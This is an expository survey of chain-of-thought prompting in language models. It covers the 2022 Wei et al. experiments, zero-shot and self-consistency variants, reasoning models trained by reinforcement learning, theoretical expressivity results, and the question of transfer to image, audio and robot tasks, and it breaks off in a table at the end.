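# Chain-of-thought prompting and how far its gains carry over to non-textual tasks

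## What a chain of thought is, and three ways a task can be non-textual

Chain-of-thought prompting gets a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to work through a problem in written steps before it answers. These steps are the chain of thought. Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google named the technique in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022). They found that sufficiently large models solved more multi-step problems when the prompt contained a few worked examples with the reasoning written out. All their problems were in text. Researchers have since tried the same idea on photographs, sound recordings, robots, and image and video generators, with mixed results. Whether the gains appear to carry over depends partly on how the chain is obtained and what it is compared with, and studies differ on both.

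### Tokens, prompts and exemplars

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Multimodal Understanding and Generation Models*, write the probability that such a model assigns to a whole sequence as a product:

$$p(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{N} p(x_i \mid x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_{i-1}; \theta)$$

Here $x_1$ to $x_N$ are the tokens and $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. To generate text, the model takes all the text so far, computes a probability for every token that could come next, picks one (in the simplest setting, the most probable), appends it and repeats the process. Each new token therefore depends on everything before it, including the tokens the model has just produced. This means that a written step can change the answer only if the model produces it before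 the answer.

The prompt is the text the user supplies at the start. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, showed how much a prompt can do with GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion weights. They placed a few solved instances of a task, called exemplars, before a new one, and the model continued the pattern. For translation, the exemplars could be English sentences with their French translations. They typically used between 10 and 100 exemplars, as many as fitted into the model's window of 2,048 tokens, and did not change the weights. The older method, fine-tuning, changes the weights by continuing the training on thousands of labelled examples or more.

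Wei and colleagues illustrate their method with an exemplar about tennis balls. Roger has 5 of them and buys 2 cans of 3; how many does he have now? The ordinary version follows this question with just "The answer is 11." The chain-of-thought version first shows the working, which is that Roger started with 5, two cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. Both prompts end with the same new question, about how many apples a cafeteria has if it had 23, used 20 to make lunch and bought 6 more. After the ordinary exemplar, the model outputs the wrong answer, 27. After the exemplar with working, it outputs 23 − 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, and the correct answer, 9.

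The 27 is a direct answer, meaning that the model goes straight from question to result. Wei and colleagues call this condition standard prompting, and it is the baseline for measuring any benefit from the chain. One apple problem does not establish a benefit, and their evidence comes from whole sets of problems. But the example shows how small the intervention is, since only the exemplar changes while the model and the question stay fixed.

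In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) got models to produce chains of thought without worked examples by adding "Let's think step by step" after the question. Their procedure runs the model twice. The first run produces the reasoning, which is then given to the model with the question and a cue such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to produce the answer in the second run.

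### Prompting and training

Before 2022, researchers had already trained models to write out steps. Wang Ling and three colleagues, in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (2017), collected about 100,000 algebra problems with written rationales and trained a model from scratch to generate the rationale and then the letter of the chosen option. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (2021), fine-tuned GPT-3 models on worked solutions from GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems they built for this purpose. Each problem takes two to eight steps, and the set became a standard test for chain-of-thought methods.

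The nearest precursor is the "scratchpad" of Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021), in *Show Your Work*. To teach a model addition, they gave it training text that works through sums such as 29 + 57 column by column. First, 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1. Then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0, so the result is 86. Most of their experiments involved training, but in one they put four solved examples in the prompt of a 137-billion-parameter model and asked it to evaluate polynomials, with no fine-tuning for the task. It got 8.8% right when it answered directly and 20.1% with the scratchpad.

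Nye's work on polynomials had therefore already elicited intermediate steps through a prompt before Wei. *Language Models Perform Reasoning via Chain of Thought*, a plain-language account by Wei and Zhou (2022), contrasts their method with earlier work that relied on fine-tuning. That contrast is accurate for most of the earlier work but leaves out the polynomials. Wei and colleagues made the approach broader. Their steps were ordinary sentences, whereas Nye's were the states of a particular algorithm, and the same method worked without fine-tuning for arithmetic, common-sense questions and symbol puzzles. A user could now try written reasoning on a new task by writing a few sentences, without a large collection of solutions to train on.

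The main ways to get a model to write a chain of thought now include prompting it with exemplars or an instruction, and fine-tuning it on written chains. Cobbe and colleagues used fine-tuning, which adjusts the model's weights to make solutions like those in the training set more probable.

The third is reinforcement learning, where the model generates its own attempts and training favours the ones that score well. The Chinese company DeepSeek describes this route in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For each question, its experimental model R1-Zero produced 16 attempts. A simple rule rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning in the required format, and no one supplied model solutions to imitate. Each attempt's reward $r_i$ then became a score relative to its group:

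$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \ldots, r_G)}$$

Training made attempts that scored above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable. During training, accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and the chains grew much longer. Models that write long chains by default as a result of such training are called reasoning models.

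That 62-point rise measures the effect of training, not the benefit of using a chain of thought. DeepSeek used a prompt template that required reasoning before the answer throughout, so the comparison is between a model with little practice at reasoning and the same model with a great deal.

On GSM8K, writing out the steps helped a fine-tuned model but hurt a prompted model of similar size. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter GPT-3 model in two ways. It solved 20.6% of the test problems when trained to write the full solution first, and 5.2% when trained to give only the final answer. Wei and colleagues prompted a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT model, which solved 4.0% with direct answers and 2.4% with written steps. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the models differ and Cobbe's also learned to use a calculator. But the effects went in opposite directions because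 training on thousands of solutions can teach a model to write better steps, whereas a prompt can only draw on what the model has already learned. Wei and colleagues observed that small models produced chains that were "fluent but illogical". *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Huang and Chang, 2022) makes the more general point that prompting may elicit reasoning but doesn't change the model's parameters, or therefore its underlying ability.

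The caution matters more for images and sound, because much of the work there involves training. Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Perception to Reasoning*, tabulate methods by data type and by how they obtain the chain of thought. Several of the image methods use prompting alone, but all three speech or audio methods in the table rely on fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. A gain from one of those three may be real, but it doesn't show what prompting alone would have achieved.

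### Input, steps and output

Wei and colleagues considered chain-of-thought prompting applicable in principle to "any text-to-text task", meaning any task whose input and output are both words. One of their tests involved robots, but the model only had to turn a written request into a list of named actions such as find, pick and put, which is still text. Tasks that go beyond text need a different kind of system, and three kinds come up repeatedly.

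A vision-language model takes images and text and answers in text. In the usual design, which Zhu and colleagues describe, an encoder turns the image into numbers, a connecting module converts those numbers into a form the language model can use, and the language model generates the reply token by token as before.

An image generator turns a description into a picture. Most are diffusion models, which start from random noise and gradually remove it, guided by the description, until a picture remains. Some instead break images into tokens and predict them in sequence, as a language model predicts words.

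A unified model both interprets and generates images. *Does Understanding Inform Generation in Unified Multimodal Models?* (2025) describes several designs. Chameleon and Janus treat both image pieces and words as tokens that a single network predicts. BAGEL also runs text and images through one network but generates images by diffusion, while Qwen-Image passes the internal states of a vision-language model to a separate diffusion component.

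A task for such systems can be non-textual in three places, and what to expect from the chain of thought depends on which one.

A task can be non-textual in its input. For example, someone shows the model a photograph and asks how many cups are on the table, or plays it a recording and asks which speaker sounds annoyed. The reasoning and the answer can still be words, and in the early work they usually were. *Visual Thoughts* (2025) treats text-only reasoning from an image as the traditional form. One way to obtain it is to have the model write a caption before it reasons. In the apple problem, every fact the chain needed (23, 20, 6) was in the question. With a photograph, the model has to get the facts out of the picture first, and if it miscounts the cups at the start, careful arithmetic afterwards will not help. This dependence of a step on the actual image, sound or scene is called grounding.

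A task can be non-textual in its intermediate steps. People often draw something when they solve a geometry problem or plan a route, and a model that can produce images can in principle do the same. *Imagine while Reasoning in Space* (2025) introduces a method in which a model generates pictures while reasoning about spatial problems. Wei and colleagues had defined the chain as steps in natural language, so a chain of pictures stretches the term, and it helps to distinguish text chains from visual chains. Neither seems to be a universal replacement for the other. In *AVTR* (2026), a system that can reason in either form did better on average when it chose the form to suit the question than when it always used words, always used images, or always used both.

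A task can also be non-textual in its output, which may be a picture, a video or a robot's movement. The chain of thought then has to influence that output, but a generator might write that the red cube belongs to the left of the blue one and still draw it on the right. Scoring also changes, because the cafeteria problem has only one correct answer, 9 apples, while many different pictures can satisfy the same request.

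A single task may be non-textual in more than one of these ways. For example, a household robot might take in a camera image, work out a plan in words and then move its arm. The input and output are non-textual, and only the plan is text.

### A fair test of transfer

To find out whether the benefit of written reasoning carries over to any of these cases, the cleanest experiment keeps the system and the question fixed and varies only the chain. Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Look Light, Think Heavy*, put this in symbols for questions about images. Let $M$ be the model, $I$ the image or images and $q$ the question. With a prompt $p_c$ that asks for reasoning, the model returns a chain $r$ and an answer $a$; with a prompt $p_d$ that asks for an immediate answer, it returns $a$ alone:

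$$r, a = M(I, p_c, q) \qquad \text{against} \qquad a = M(I, p_d, q)$$

The difference in accuracy between the two conditions is the effect of the chain of thought for that model on those questions. Jin and colleagues also compare reasoning models with their base models, but they report those results separately because that comparison tests the effect of training.

The direct-answer score is easy to get wrong because it can depend heavily on how the prompt is worded. Kojima and colleagues tested one model on StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that each require several facts, using two wordings of the cue that asks for the result. With a cue fitted to the answer format, the model scored 12.7% directly and 54.8% with a chain, an apparent gain of 42 points. With the plain cue "The answer is", it scored 54.3% directly and 52.3% with a chain, a small loss. The 12.7% score is far below what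 random guessing would achieve, which suggests that the model often failed to give a usable yes or no. On a task about tracking coin flips, the chain still helped with the plain cue, but the gain fell from 79 points to 34.

Chain-of-thought prompting is also harder to test on newer models, because many of them write out steps unasked. In *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) gave eight models 198 graduate-level science questions, asking each question 25 times under each of three conditions: an instruction to answer directly, an instruction to think step by step, and no instruction. With no instruction, many of the models without special reasoning training still produced a short chain. Using those replies as the baseline means comparing one chain with another, which will probably show little difference. Reasoning models may reason before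 the visible reply even when told to answer directly. Telling them to think step by step changed their average scores by only about 3% in either direction, which is little evidence of how they would do with no reasoning.

When the output is a picture or a movement, it is also important to check that both sides of a comparison use the "same system". Zhao and colleagues describe RPG, a method in which a multimodal language model works out a spatial layout from the user's request and a diffusion model then draws it. If RPG beats the diffusion model alone, the gain may come from the written layout, but it may also come from the knowledge that a second, capable model adds. A fairer comparison would keep both models and have the language model pass on the request without first working out a layout.

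## The 2022 experiment: arithmetic, common sense and symbol tasks

Wei and colleagues wrote eight exemplars by hand, all short word problems like the one about tennis balls, and solved each in a few sentences. The direct-answer prompt contained the same eight questions with only their answers. They did not tune the exemplars to raise the scores, and they used the same eight for four of their five sets of word problems.

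The datasets differ mostly in how much work a problem takes. MAWPS has both one-step and multi-step problems, SVAMP and ASDiv contain fairly simple word problems, and all 1,319 test problems in GSM8K need more than one step. AQuA consists of multiple-choice algebra problems, so its prompt used four exemplars from its own training set.

The models came from five families: OpenAI's GPT-3 and Codex, and Google's LaMDA, PaLM and UL2. GPT-3, LaMDA and PaLM each came in several sizes, together ranging from 350 million to 540 billion parameters. All the models used greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable next token, so each question produced one chain and one answer.

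### Word problems

On GSM8K, the largest PaLM model solved 17.9% of the problems with direct answers and 56.9% with chains of thought. GPT-3 went from 15.6% to 46.9% and Codex from 19.7% to 63.1%. UL2's score hardly changed, and the small LaMDA models did worse with chains than without. The table also includes results for two subsets of MAWPS, one of single-step problems and one of multi-step problems. Each cell gives the percentage correct with direct answers, then with chains.

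| Model | One step (SingleOp) | Several steps (MultiArith) | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA 420M | 2.8 → 1.0 | 5.8 → 1.5 | 2.6 → 0.4 |
| LaMDA 8B | 8.0 → 7.0 | 5.2 → 2.4 | 3.2 → 1.6 |
| LaMDA 68B | 36.5 → 40.8 | 8.7 → 32.4 | 5.7 → 8.2 |
| LaMDA 137B | 73.2 → 76.2 | 7.6 → 44.9 | 6.5 → 14.3 |
| UL2 20B | 24.9 → 27.2 | 5.0 → 10.7 | 4.1 → 4.4 |
| PaLM 8B | 41.8 → 46.6 | 4.2 → 15.8 | 4.9 → 4.1 |
| PaLM 62B | 87.9 → 85.6 | 7.3 → 73.7 | 9.6 → 29.9 |
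| PaLM 540B | 94.1 → 94.1 | 42.2 → 94.7 | 17.9 → 56.9 |
| GPT-3 175B | 90.9 → 88.8 | 33.8 → 91.7 | 15.6 → 46.9 |
| Codex | 93.1 → 91.8 | 44.0 → 96.2 | 19.7 → 63.1 |

Increasing model size improved accuracy much more when the model wrote out its reasoning steps. Between the smallest and largest PaLM models, accuracy on GSM8K rose by 13 percentage points with direct answers and by almost 53 with chain-of-thought prompting.

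Chain-of-thought prompting helped little on one-step problems, and GPT-3 and Codex scored a point or two lower with it. Part of the reason is that the largest models already solved more than 90% of these problems, which left little room to improve. But LaMDA 137B started at 73.2% and still gained only 3 points, compared with 37 on problems of several steps. The number of steps therefore also seems to affect the gain.

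PaLM's 56.9% also narrowly beat the previous best result on GSM8K, which was 55%. That result came from a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on thousands of solutions and paired with a second trained model, which picked the most promising of several attempts. But PaLM is about three times as large. GPT-3 at 175 billion parameters, the same size as the fine-tuned model, reached only 46.9% by prompting, so PaLM's result doesn't show that eight exemplars could replace a training set.

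### Common sense, robot plans and symbols

The gains on questions about everyday knowledge were smaller and less regular. The best result was in judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as one in which the footballer João Moutinho catches a pass in an American football game. In its chain of thought, the model names the player's sport and the sport the action belongs to, then compares them. PaLM 540B's score rose from 80.5% to 95.4%, compared with 84% for an unaided sports enthusiast. On questions about dates, it rose from 49.0% to 65.3%.

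StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions such as whether a pear would sink in water, which requires recalling the density of a pear and comparing it with that of water. With chains, PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 68.6% to 77.8% in the full results, although the paper's main text gives the second figure as 75.6%. GPT-3 didn't gain, scoring 65.9% with direct answers and 65.4% with chains.

CommonsenseQA (CSQA) gave the weakest results. PaLM gained less than 2 points, while GPT-3 fell from 79.5% to 73.5% and Codex from 82.3% to 77.9%. The exemplars suggest a reason. For a question about where Sammy might go to find people, the chain of thought is that the answer must be a place with a lot of people and that, of the choices, only populated areas have them. This repeats the question and then picks an option, with hardly any intermediate result for the model to build on.

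In SayCan, the text-only robot-planning task, the prompt listed places (counter, table, trash) and objects (apple, sponge, several kinds of crisps and drinks), followed by a person's request. The model had to write a plan using only those places and objects. In the chain-of-thought version, it first wrote a sentence of explanation, for example that the user wants food that isn't fruit, so an energy bar would do. PaLM 540B's accuracy rose from 80.8% to 91.7%. The test had only 120 requests, so the gain amounts to 13 more correct plans.

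Some of PaLM's mistakes on this task are relevant to images. When a user asked for a drink other than Coke, PaLM generated an explanation that it would bring a Sprite, which was not on the list of objects. When asked for something salty, it selected a lime soda, although the list included crisps. These grounding failures happened even though the scene was described in words. A system that has to identify the objects in a photograph first has more chances to make mistakes.

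The symbol tasks tested whether a model could apply a procedure to longer inputs. In one task, the model had to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". All the exemplars used two-word names. On new two-word names, PaLM 540B scored 7.6% with direct answers and about 99% with chains of thought. With chains of thought, it still scored 94.8% on three-word names and 63.0% on four-word names, while direct answers failed almost completely.

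In the other task, a coin starts heads up, some people flip it and others don't, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. LaMDA 137B scored 49.0% when answering directly, about what guessing would give, and 99.6% with chains of thought. The larger PaLM models could already answer directly when there were two people, as in the exemplars. With three people, PaLM 62B scored 43.9% directly and 91.0% with chains of thought. With four, it scored 38.3% and 72.4%.

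Wei and colleagues call these toy tasks because the exemplars supply the whole procedure and the model only has to repeat it with new symbols. But they isolate a model's ability to follow a written procedure for more steps than its examples show, while word problems also test knowledge and reading.

### What the gain depends on

A chain of thought might help because it can include an equation, because it adds tokens before the answer, or because it puts related facts into the text. Wei and colleagues tested these explanations separately by changing the exemplars. The results are clearest for LaMDA 137B, which solved 6.5% of GSM8K problems when answering directly and 14.3% with full chains.

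One version tested whether the chain helps merely by setting up the right sum, using exemplars that gave only an equation before the answer. This did not help on GSM8K, where the model scored 5.4%. On MAWPS, where many problems take one or two steps, it raised accuracy from 43.2% to 50.1%, compared with 57.9% for full chains. So an equation is useful when the model can derive it directly from the question, and GSM8K questions usually need more interpretation.

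Wei and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a problem in which Mike plays ping-pong for 40 minutes. He scores 4 points in the first 20 minutes and 25% more in the second 20, and the model must find his total. With the equation-only prompt, LaMDA wrote (4 + 20 × 0.25) = 6, taking a quarter of the 20 minutes instead of a quarter of the 4 points. With a full chain, it calculated 4 × 1.25 = 5 points for the second period, then added 4 + 5 to get the correct total of 9.

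The example is a little messier than the paper suggests, because the faulty equation gives the right answer, 9, when calculated correctly (20 × 0.25 is 5). LaMDA set up the equation wrongly and then miscalculated it. The chain of thought avoided both mistakes by giving each quantity its own sentence, which kept "25% more" applied to the points.

The second explanation was that a chain gives the model extra computation. Every token a model writes gives it another pass through its network before it has to answer, and harder problems tend to get longer chains. To test this, Wei and colleagues had the model write a row of dots as long as the equation needed to solve the problem. Accuracy on GSM8K was 6.4%, about the same as with direct answers. This suggests that extra passes don't help an ordinary prompted model unless the tokens carry content, though models trained to use filler can behave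 differently. The dots also gave the model fewer passes than a full chain would, because a chain in full sentences is longer than its equation.

The exemplars evidently help because the model uses the steps it writes, not simply because they activate relevant knowledge. If they only activated knowledge, the position of the reasoning shouldn't matter, so Wei and colleagues tested this by moving it to after the answer. The prompt then held the same information, but the model had to answer before writing any steps of its own. It scored 6.1% on GSM8K and 0% on the last-letter task, where full chains reached 77.5%.

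Together, the tests suggest that reasoning steps help most when they come before the answer and state intermediate results in words, but they don't show how the network uses those steps.

### Errors in the chains, and who wrote the exemplars

Wei and colleagues read 50 chains that LaMDA 137B had written for GSM8K problems it answered correctly, to see whether they made sense. Nearly all were sound. Some reached the right answer by luck; the count is one in the appendix and two in the main text. In the lucky case from the appendix count, a third of 36 penguins go swimming and another third go into a cave. The model calculated that each group had 12 penguins, then gave 12 as the number left without subtracting anything.

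They also read 50 chains that led to wrong answers, and sorted them by what it would take to repair them:

- 8% needed only correct arithmetic. One chain set up 3 × 25 × 8 properly for the thorns on some rose bushes and got 300, where the answer is 600.
- 16% had the right reasoning in words but put a wrong number into an equation.
- 22% lacked one step. A cook has one recipe with 20 instructions and another with twice as many, and the model stopped at 40 without adding the two.
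- 54% needed substantial rewriting, mostly because the model had misunderstood the question.

Giving LaMDA a calculator for its equations raised its score only from 14.3% to 17.8%, which is consistent with the small share of errors that were purely arithmetic. The high rate of sound chains among correct answers is partly due to the test, since it is hard to reach the right number by accident. Wei and colleagues warn that a model is much more likely to reach the right answer through bad reasoning on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

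To test whether the results depended on one person's way of writing exemplars, two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight questions. LaMDA scored 14.3% on GSM8K with the original solutions, and 15.5% and 17.6% with the new ones. Three more sets of exemplars, taken from solutions that crowd workers had written for GSM8K, each gave about 12.6%. All of these scores were well above the 6.5% LaMDA got when prompted for direct answers.

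Results on the coin task were much less stable. LaMDA scored 99.6% with one person's exemplars and 71.4% with another's, compared with about 50% when it answered directly. In an early trial, the team tried to get a model to reverse a list of five items. Two team members couldn't write a chain of thought that worked, but a third wrote one that solved the task perfectly. A failed prompt is therefore weak evidence that written reasoning can't help with a task, since someone else's wording might succeed.

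### When to expect a gain, and how far the claim went

From these results, Wei and colleagues drew three conditions for a large gain. The task should be hard and need several steps, the model should be large, and the scaling curve should be fairly flat, meaning that direct answers improve little as models grow. GSM8K with PaLM 540B meets all three. One-step problems don't meet the first, and there is little to gain when a model can already solve nearly all of them. The conditions summarize the experiments. Wei and colleagues call them an intuition and had not yet tested them on new tasks.

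Wei and colleagues thought the method was potentially applicable beyond text-to-text tasks, to "any task that humans can solve via language", which was a broader claim than they tested. Wei and Zhou left out "potentially" in their plain-language account. The paper leaves tasks such as translation to future work.

That wording makes a useful distinction for images and sound. People can solve a word problem by reasoning in sentences, but they don't usually count the cups in a photograph or notice annoyance in a voice that way. The 2022 experiments gave good reason to expect chains to help with any calculation or inference that follows perception, but no reason to expect them to improve perception itself.

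### "Let's think step by step"

Two follow-ups that year changed how people used the method. In one, Kojima and colleagues tested their bare instruction without exemplars. With the instruction, a 2022 version of GPT-3 solved 78.7% of the MultiArith problems, up from 17.7%, and 40.7% of the GSM8K problems, up from 10.4%. PaLM 540B showed similar gains, from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. The plainer answer cue that eliminated the gain on StrategyQA made little difference to these arithmetic results. With that cue, GPT-3 still improved from 12.5% to 40.5% on GSM8K.

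The model did better still with eight exemplars that included chains, scoring 93.0% on MultiArith and 48.7% on GSM8K, compared with 33.8% and 15.6% for eight exemplars without chains. Most of the benefit therefore came from getting the model to write steps, and showing it how to write them added less.

The wording of the instruction mattered too. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith:

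| Phrase | Accuracy on MultiArith |
|---|---|
| "Let's think step by step." | 78.7% |
| "Let's think about this logically." | 74.5% |
| "Let's think" | 57.5% |
| "Don't think. Just feel." | 18.8% |
| "Abrakadabra!" | 15.5% |
| No phrase | 17.7% |

Phrases that encouraged reasoning raised the score, while irrelevant or misleading ones left it about the same or lowered it. Exemplars poorly matched to the task could be worse than none. When the prompt contained worked common-sense questions with lettered options, GPT-3 scored 27.0% on MultiArith, far below its score with the instruction alone.

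The instruction did not help with common sense, and accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell from 68.8% to 64.6%. Some of the chains were reasonable but led to wrong answers. When asked what is necessary for getting in shape, the model discussed exercise, diet and sleep, then chose three of the five options, although the question allowed only one. Kojima and colleagues take the quality of such chains as a sign of better reasoning that accuracy does not measure. They may be right, but the model is still less useful for this task if it does not choose a single answer.

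Newer models seem to need exemplars even less. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting: Zero-shot Can Be Stronger than Few-shot* (2025) retested the value of exemplars for instruction-tuned models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using GSM8K and a harder mathematics set. Every prompt already asked the model to reason step by step, so exemplars could help only by adding something beyond that request.

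### Voting over many chains

Greedy decoding commits the model to a single chain, and one early slip can spoil the rest. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, let the model choose its tokens with some randomness and collected 40 chains for each question. They then ignored the reasoning and counted the final answers:

$$\hat{a} = \arg\max_{a} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \mathbb{1}(a_i = a)$$

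Here $a_i$ is the answer at the end of chain $i$, $m$ is the number of chains, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the chain's answer is $a$ and 0 otherwise. The formula selects the most common answer. The idea is that correct chains can reach the same answer by different routes, while mistakes tend to lead to different answers.

In one problem, Henry makes two stops on a 60-mile bike ride, the first after 20 miles and the second 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. With greedy decoding, PaLM subtracted 20 from 60 and answered 40. The paper also prints two sampled chains that both reach the correct answer, 25. One computed 60 − 20 − 15, and the other placed the second stop at mile 45 and subtracted 20.

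On GSM8K, voting raised PaLM 540B from 56.5% to 74.4% and a version of Codex from 60.1% to 78.0%. UL2 rose only from 4.1% to 7.3%, because a vote can't help much when nearly all the chains are wrong. To check whether repetition alone explained the gain, Wang and colleagues also ran LaMDA 137B greedily with 40 different orderings of the exemplars and took a vote. That gave 19.2% on GSM8K, against 27.7% for 40 sampled chains and 17.1% for one greedy chain, so most of the gain came from the variety in the reasoning.

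Voting also improved on direct answers in some tasks where a single chain had lowered accuracy. On e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, PaLM scored 85.8% directly, 81.0% with one chain and 88.4% with the vote. Because this compares 40 chains with one direct answer, it is better evidence of what a user can achieve than of the value of a chain. Each added chain requires more computation, although Wang and colleagues found that 5 or 10 were usually enough for most of the gain.

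Voting among chains of thought requires answers that a program can tally. Forty chains about Henry's ride can reach the same answer, 25, but 40 generated pictures will all differ, so a vote would first require a way to measure which pictures count as the same answer.

### What happened to the 100-billion threshold

Wei and colleagues reported that chain-of-thought prompting helped only in models of around 100 billion parameters or more. They called this an emergent ability, meaning that researchers could not have predicted it from the results of smaller models. Small models wrote chains that were repetitive, never reached an answer or misinterpreted the question. When asked how many 6-inch pieces can be cut from 4 feet of wire, PaLM 62B multiplied 4 by 6 and answered 24, while PaLM 540B converted the length to 48 inches and correctly answered 8.

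The threshold of 100 billion parameters was only approximate even in 2022, and it fit LaMDA and GPT-3 better than PaLM. Chain-of-thought prompting tripled PaLM 62B's score on GSM8K and raised its MultiArith score from 7.3% to 73.7%. Even PaLM 8B gained more than 11 points on MultiArith.

Part of the apparent jump may also come from the scoring. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts an argument by Schaeffer and colleagues that all-or-nothing measures such as exact-match accuracy can make smooth progress look sudden. By a rough calculation, raising a model's accuracy on each step of a word problem from 50% to 90% would raise the share of five-step problems it solves from about 3% to about 59%. This could explain why the curve is so steep, but not why some small models did worse with chain-of-thought prompting than without it.

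Models far below 100 billion parameters now gain a great deal from prompting alone. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, compared direct answers with chains on 800 GSM8K problems. Qwen-2.5-7B rose from 23.1% to 91.1% and Llama-3.1-8B from 13.8% to 73.6%. In 2022, a GPT model with 6.7 billion parameters had lost accuracy with chains on the same kind of problem. Kurtulush limited direct answers to 32 tokens, which left the models almost no room for working. As in 2022, the big gains were in mathematics, and a meta-analysis of more than 100 papers found the same pattern. In *FOR-Prompting* (2025), an even smaller Llama model, with 1 billion parameters, rose from 7% to 23% on GSM8K.

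These models are no larger than those that failed in 2022, so something other than size must have changed, most likely training. *LightReasoner* (2025) reports GSM8K scores for two versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which are the same size. The version without instruction training scored 42.5% with a plain question-and-answer prompt and 38.4% with a chain-of-thought prompt. The instruction-trained version scored 56.5% and 84.8%. The chain-of-thought prompt therefore lowered the first version's score by about 4 points and raised the second's by about 28. The plain prompt didn't forbid working, so neither 42.5% nor 56.5% is a strict direct-answer score.

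Small models can also learn from larger ones to write chains of thought. According to *Does self-distillation improve reasoning?* (2026), the Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters acquired their "thinking" mode, in which they reason before replying, through fine-tuning and further training guided by the largest models in the series.

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report the most striking result of this kind in *Tiny Model, Big Logic*. They trained VibeThinker-1.5B first on a varied collection of solutions and then by reinforcement learning. On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, the base model scored 6.7 out of 100 and the trained model scored 80.3, slightly above the 79.8 scored by DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters. As with DeepSeek's own results, the 74-point rise measures the effect of training, but it also shows that a model with 1.5 billion parameters can complete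 a long mathematical argument.

Prompting may still require a minimum model size. *Unveiling Reasoning Thresholds in Language Models* (2025) places that minimum between 1.5 and 1.6 billion parameters for proof by contradiction, and between 774 million and 1.1 billion for a simpler argument that works through alternatives. Fine-tuning on worked examples improved models below those sizes. Knowledge is harder to fit into a small model than procedure is, and Xu and colleagues acknowledge that small models still score considerably lower than large ones on general-knowledge tests.

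## Why writing out steps can help a language model

A transformer, the network design behind GPT-3, PaLM and most later language models, does a fixed amount of work on each token. The token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer can combine it with what the layer below computed for earlier tokens. One layer can do many operations in parallel, but an operation that depends on another's result has to happen in a higher layer. After the top layer, the model outputs a token, whether or not it has finished the problem.

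Writing out a step gets around this limit. The written token becomes input to the first layer, so the next pass can start from that result instead of deriving it again. *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes this as an increase in the model's "effective depth", which grows with the length of the chain.

### Coins and cups

Suppose a coin starts heads up. Ana turns it over, Ben doesn't, and then Cal and Dee both do. A model that writes out its steps can record which side is up after each person's turn, giving tails, tails, heads, tails. Each entry depends only on the previous one and what the next person does, so each step would be no harder with 100 people.

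The coin task has a shortcut, though, because the order of the flips doesn't matter. A model could count them all at once (three) and check whether the total is odd. In training experiments in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024), a single layer was enough for this kind of odd-or-even problem. LaMDA's direct answers on the coin task in 2022 were no better than chance, probably because it had not learned the shortcut rather than because a transformer can't carry it out.

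Tracking shuffled objects is harder because the order of the swaps matters, not just their number. If five cups start in the order ABCDE, swapping the first two gives BACDE, then swapping the second and third gives BCADE, and swapping the first two again gives CBADE. The same three swaps in another order can give ACBDE. Li and colleagues trained small transformers to combine long sequences of such rearrangements. Models that wrote the order after each rearrangement solved the task, while models without written steps mostly scored about 20%, the same as guessing among five options. As a control, they trained other models to predict the same intermediate orders but didn't let them write the orders down and read them back. Those models still did badly, so the benefit came from reusing the results and not just from richer training data.

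### What a given number of steps makes possible

Feng and colleagues proved a version of this for two school tasks, evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. To keep the proofs manageable, they replaced ordinary numbers with remainders after division by a prime. They also limited the precision of the model's internal numbers, as real hardware does. They showed that a transformer with a fixed number of layers must grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the problem if it has to answer directly. A model of constant size is enough when it can write out steps, with five layers for arithmetic and four for equations. In each line, the model carries out one operation and copies the rest.

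The impossibility half depends on the conjecture that $\mathsf{TC}^0 \neq \mathsf{NC}^1$. $\mathsf{TC}^0$ contains the problems that a circuit of reasonable size can solve in a fixed number of parallel rounds, however long the input. $\mathsf{NC}^1$ lets the number of rounds grow slowly with the input's length, and complexity theorists widely believe that this makes it the larger class.

Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, asked how much a chain of a given length adds. They write $\mathsf{CoT}(t(n))$ for the problems that some transformer can solve with $t(n)$ written steps on an input of length $n$, and prove that

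$$\mathsf{TIME}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{CoT}(t(n)) \subseteq \mathsf{SPACE}(t(n) + \log n)$$

The left side means that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, by writing one step for each step the machine takes. The right side means that the transformer can do no more than a Turing machine could with about as much memory as the chain has steps.

| Written steps | What a transformer can solve |
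|---|---|
| None | Only problems in $\mathsf{TC}^0$ |
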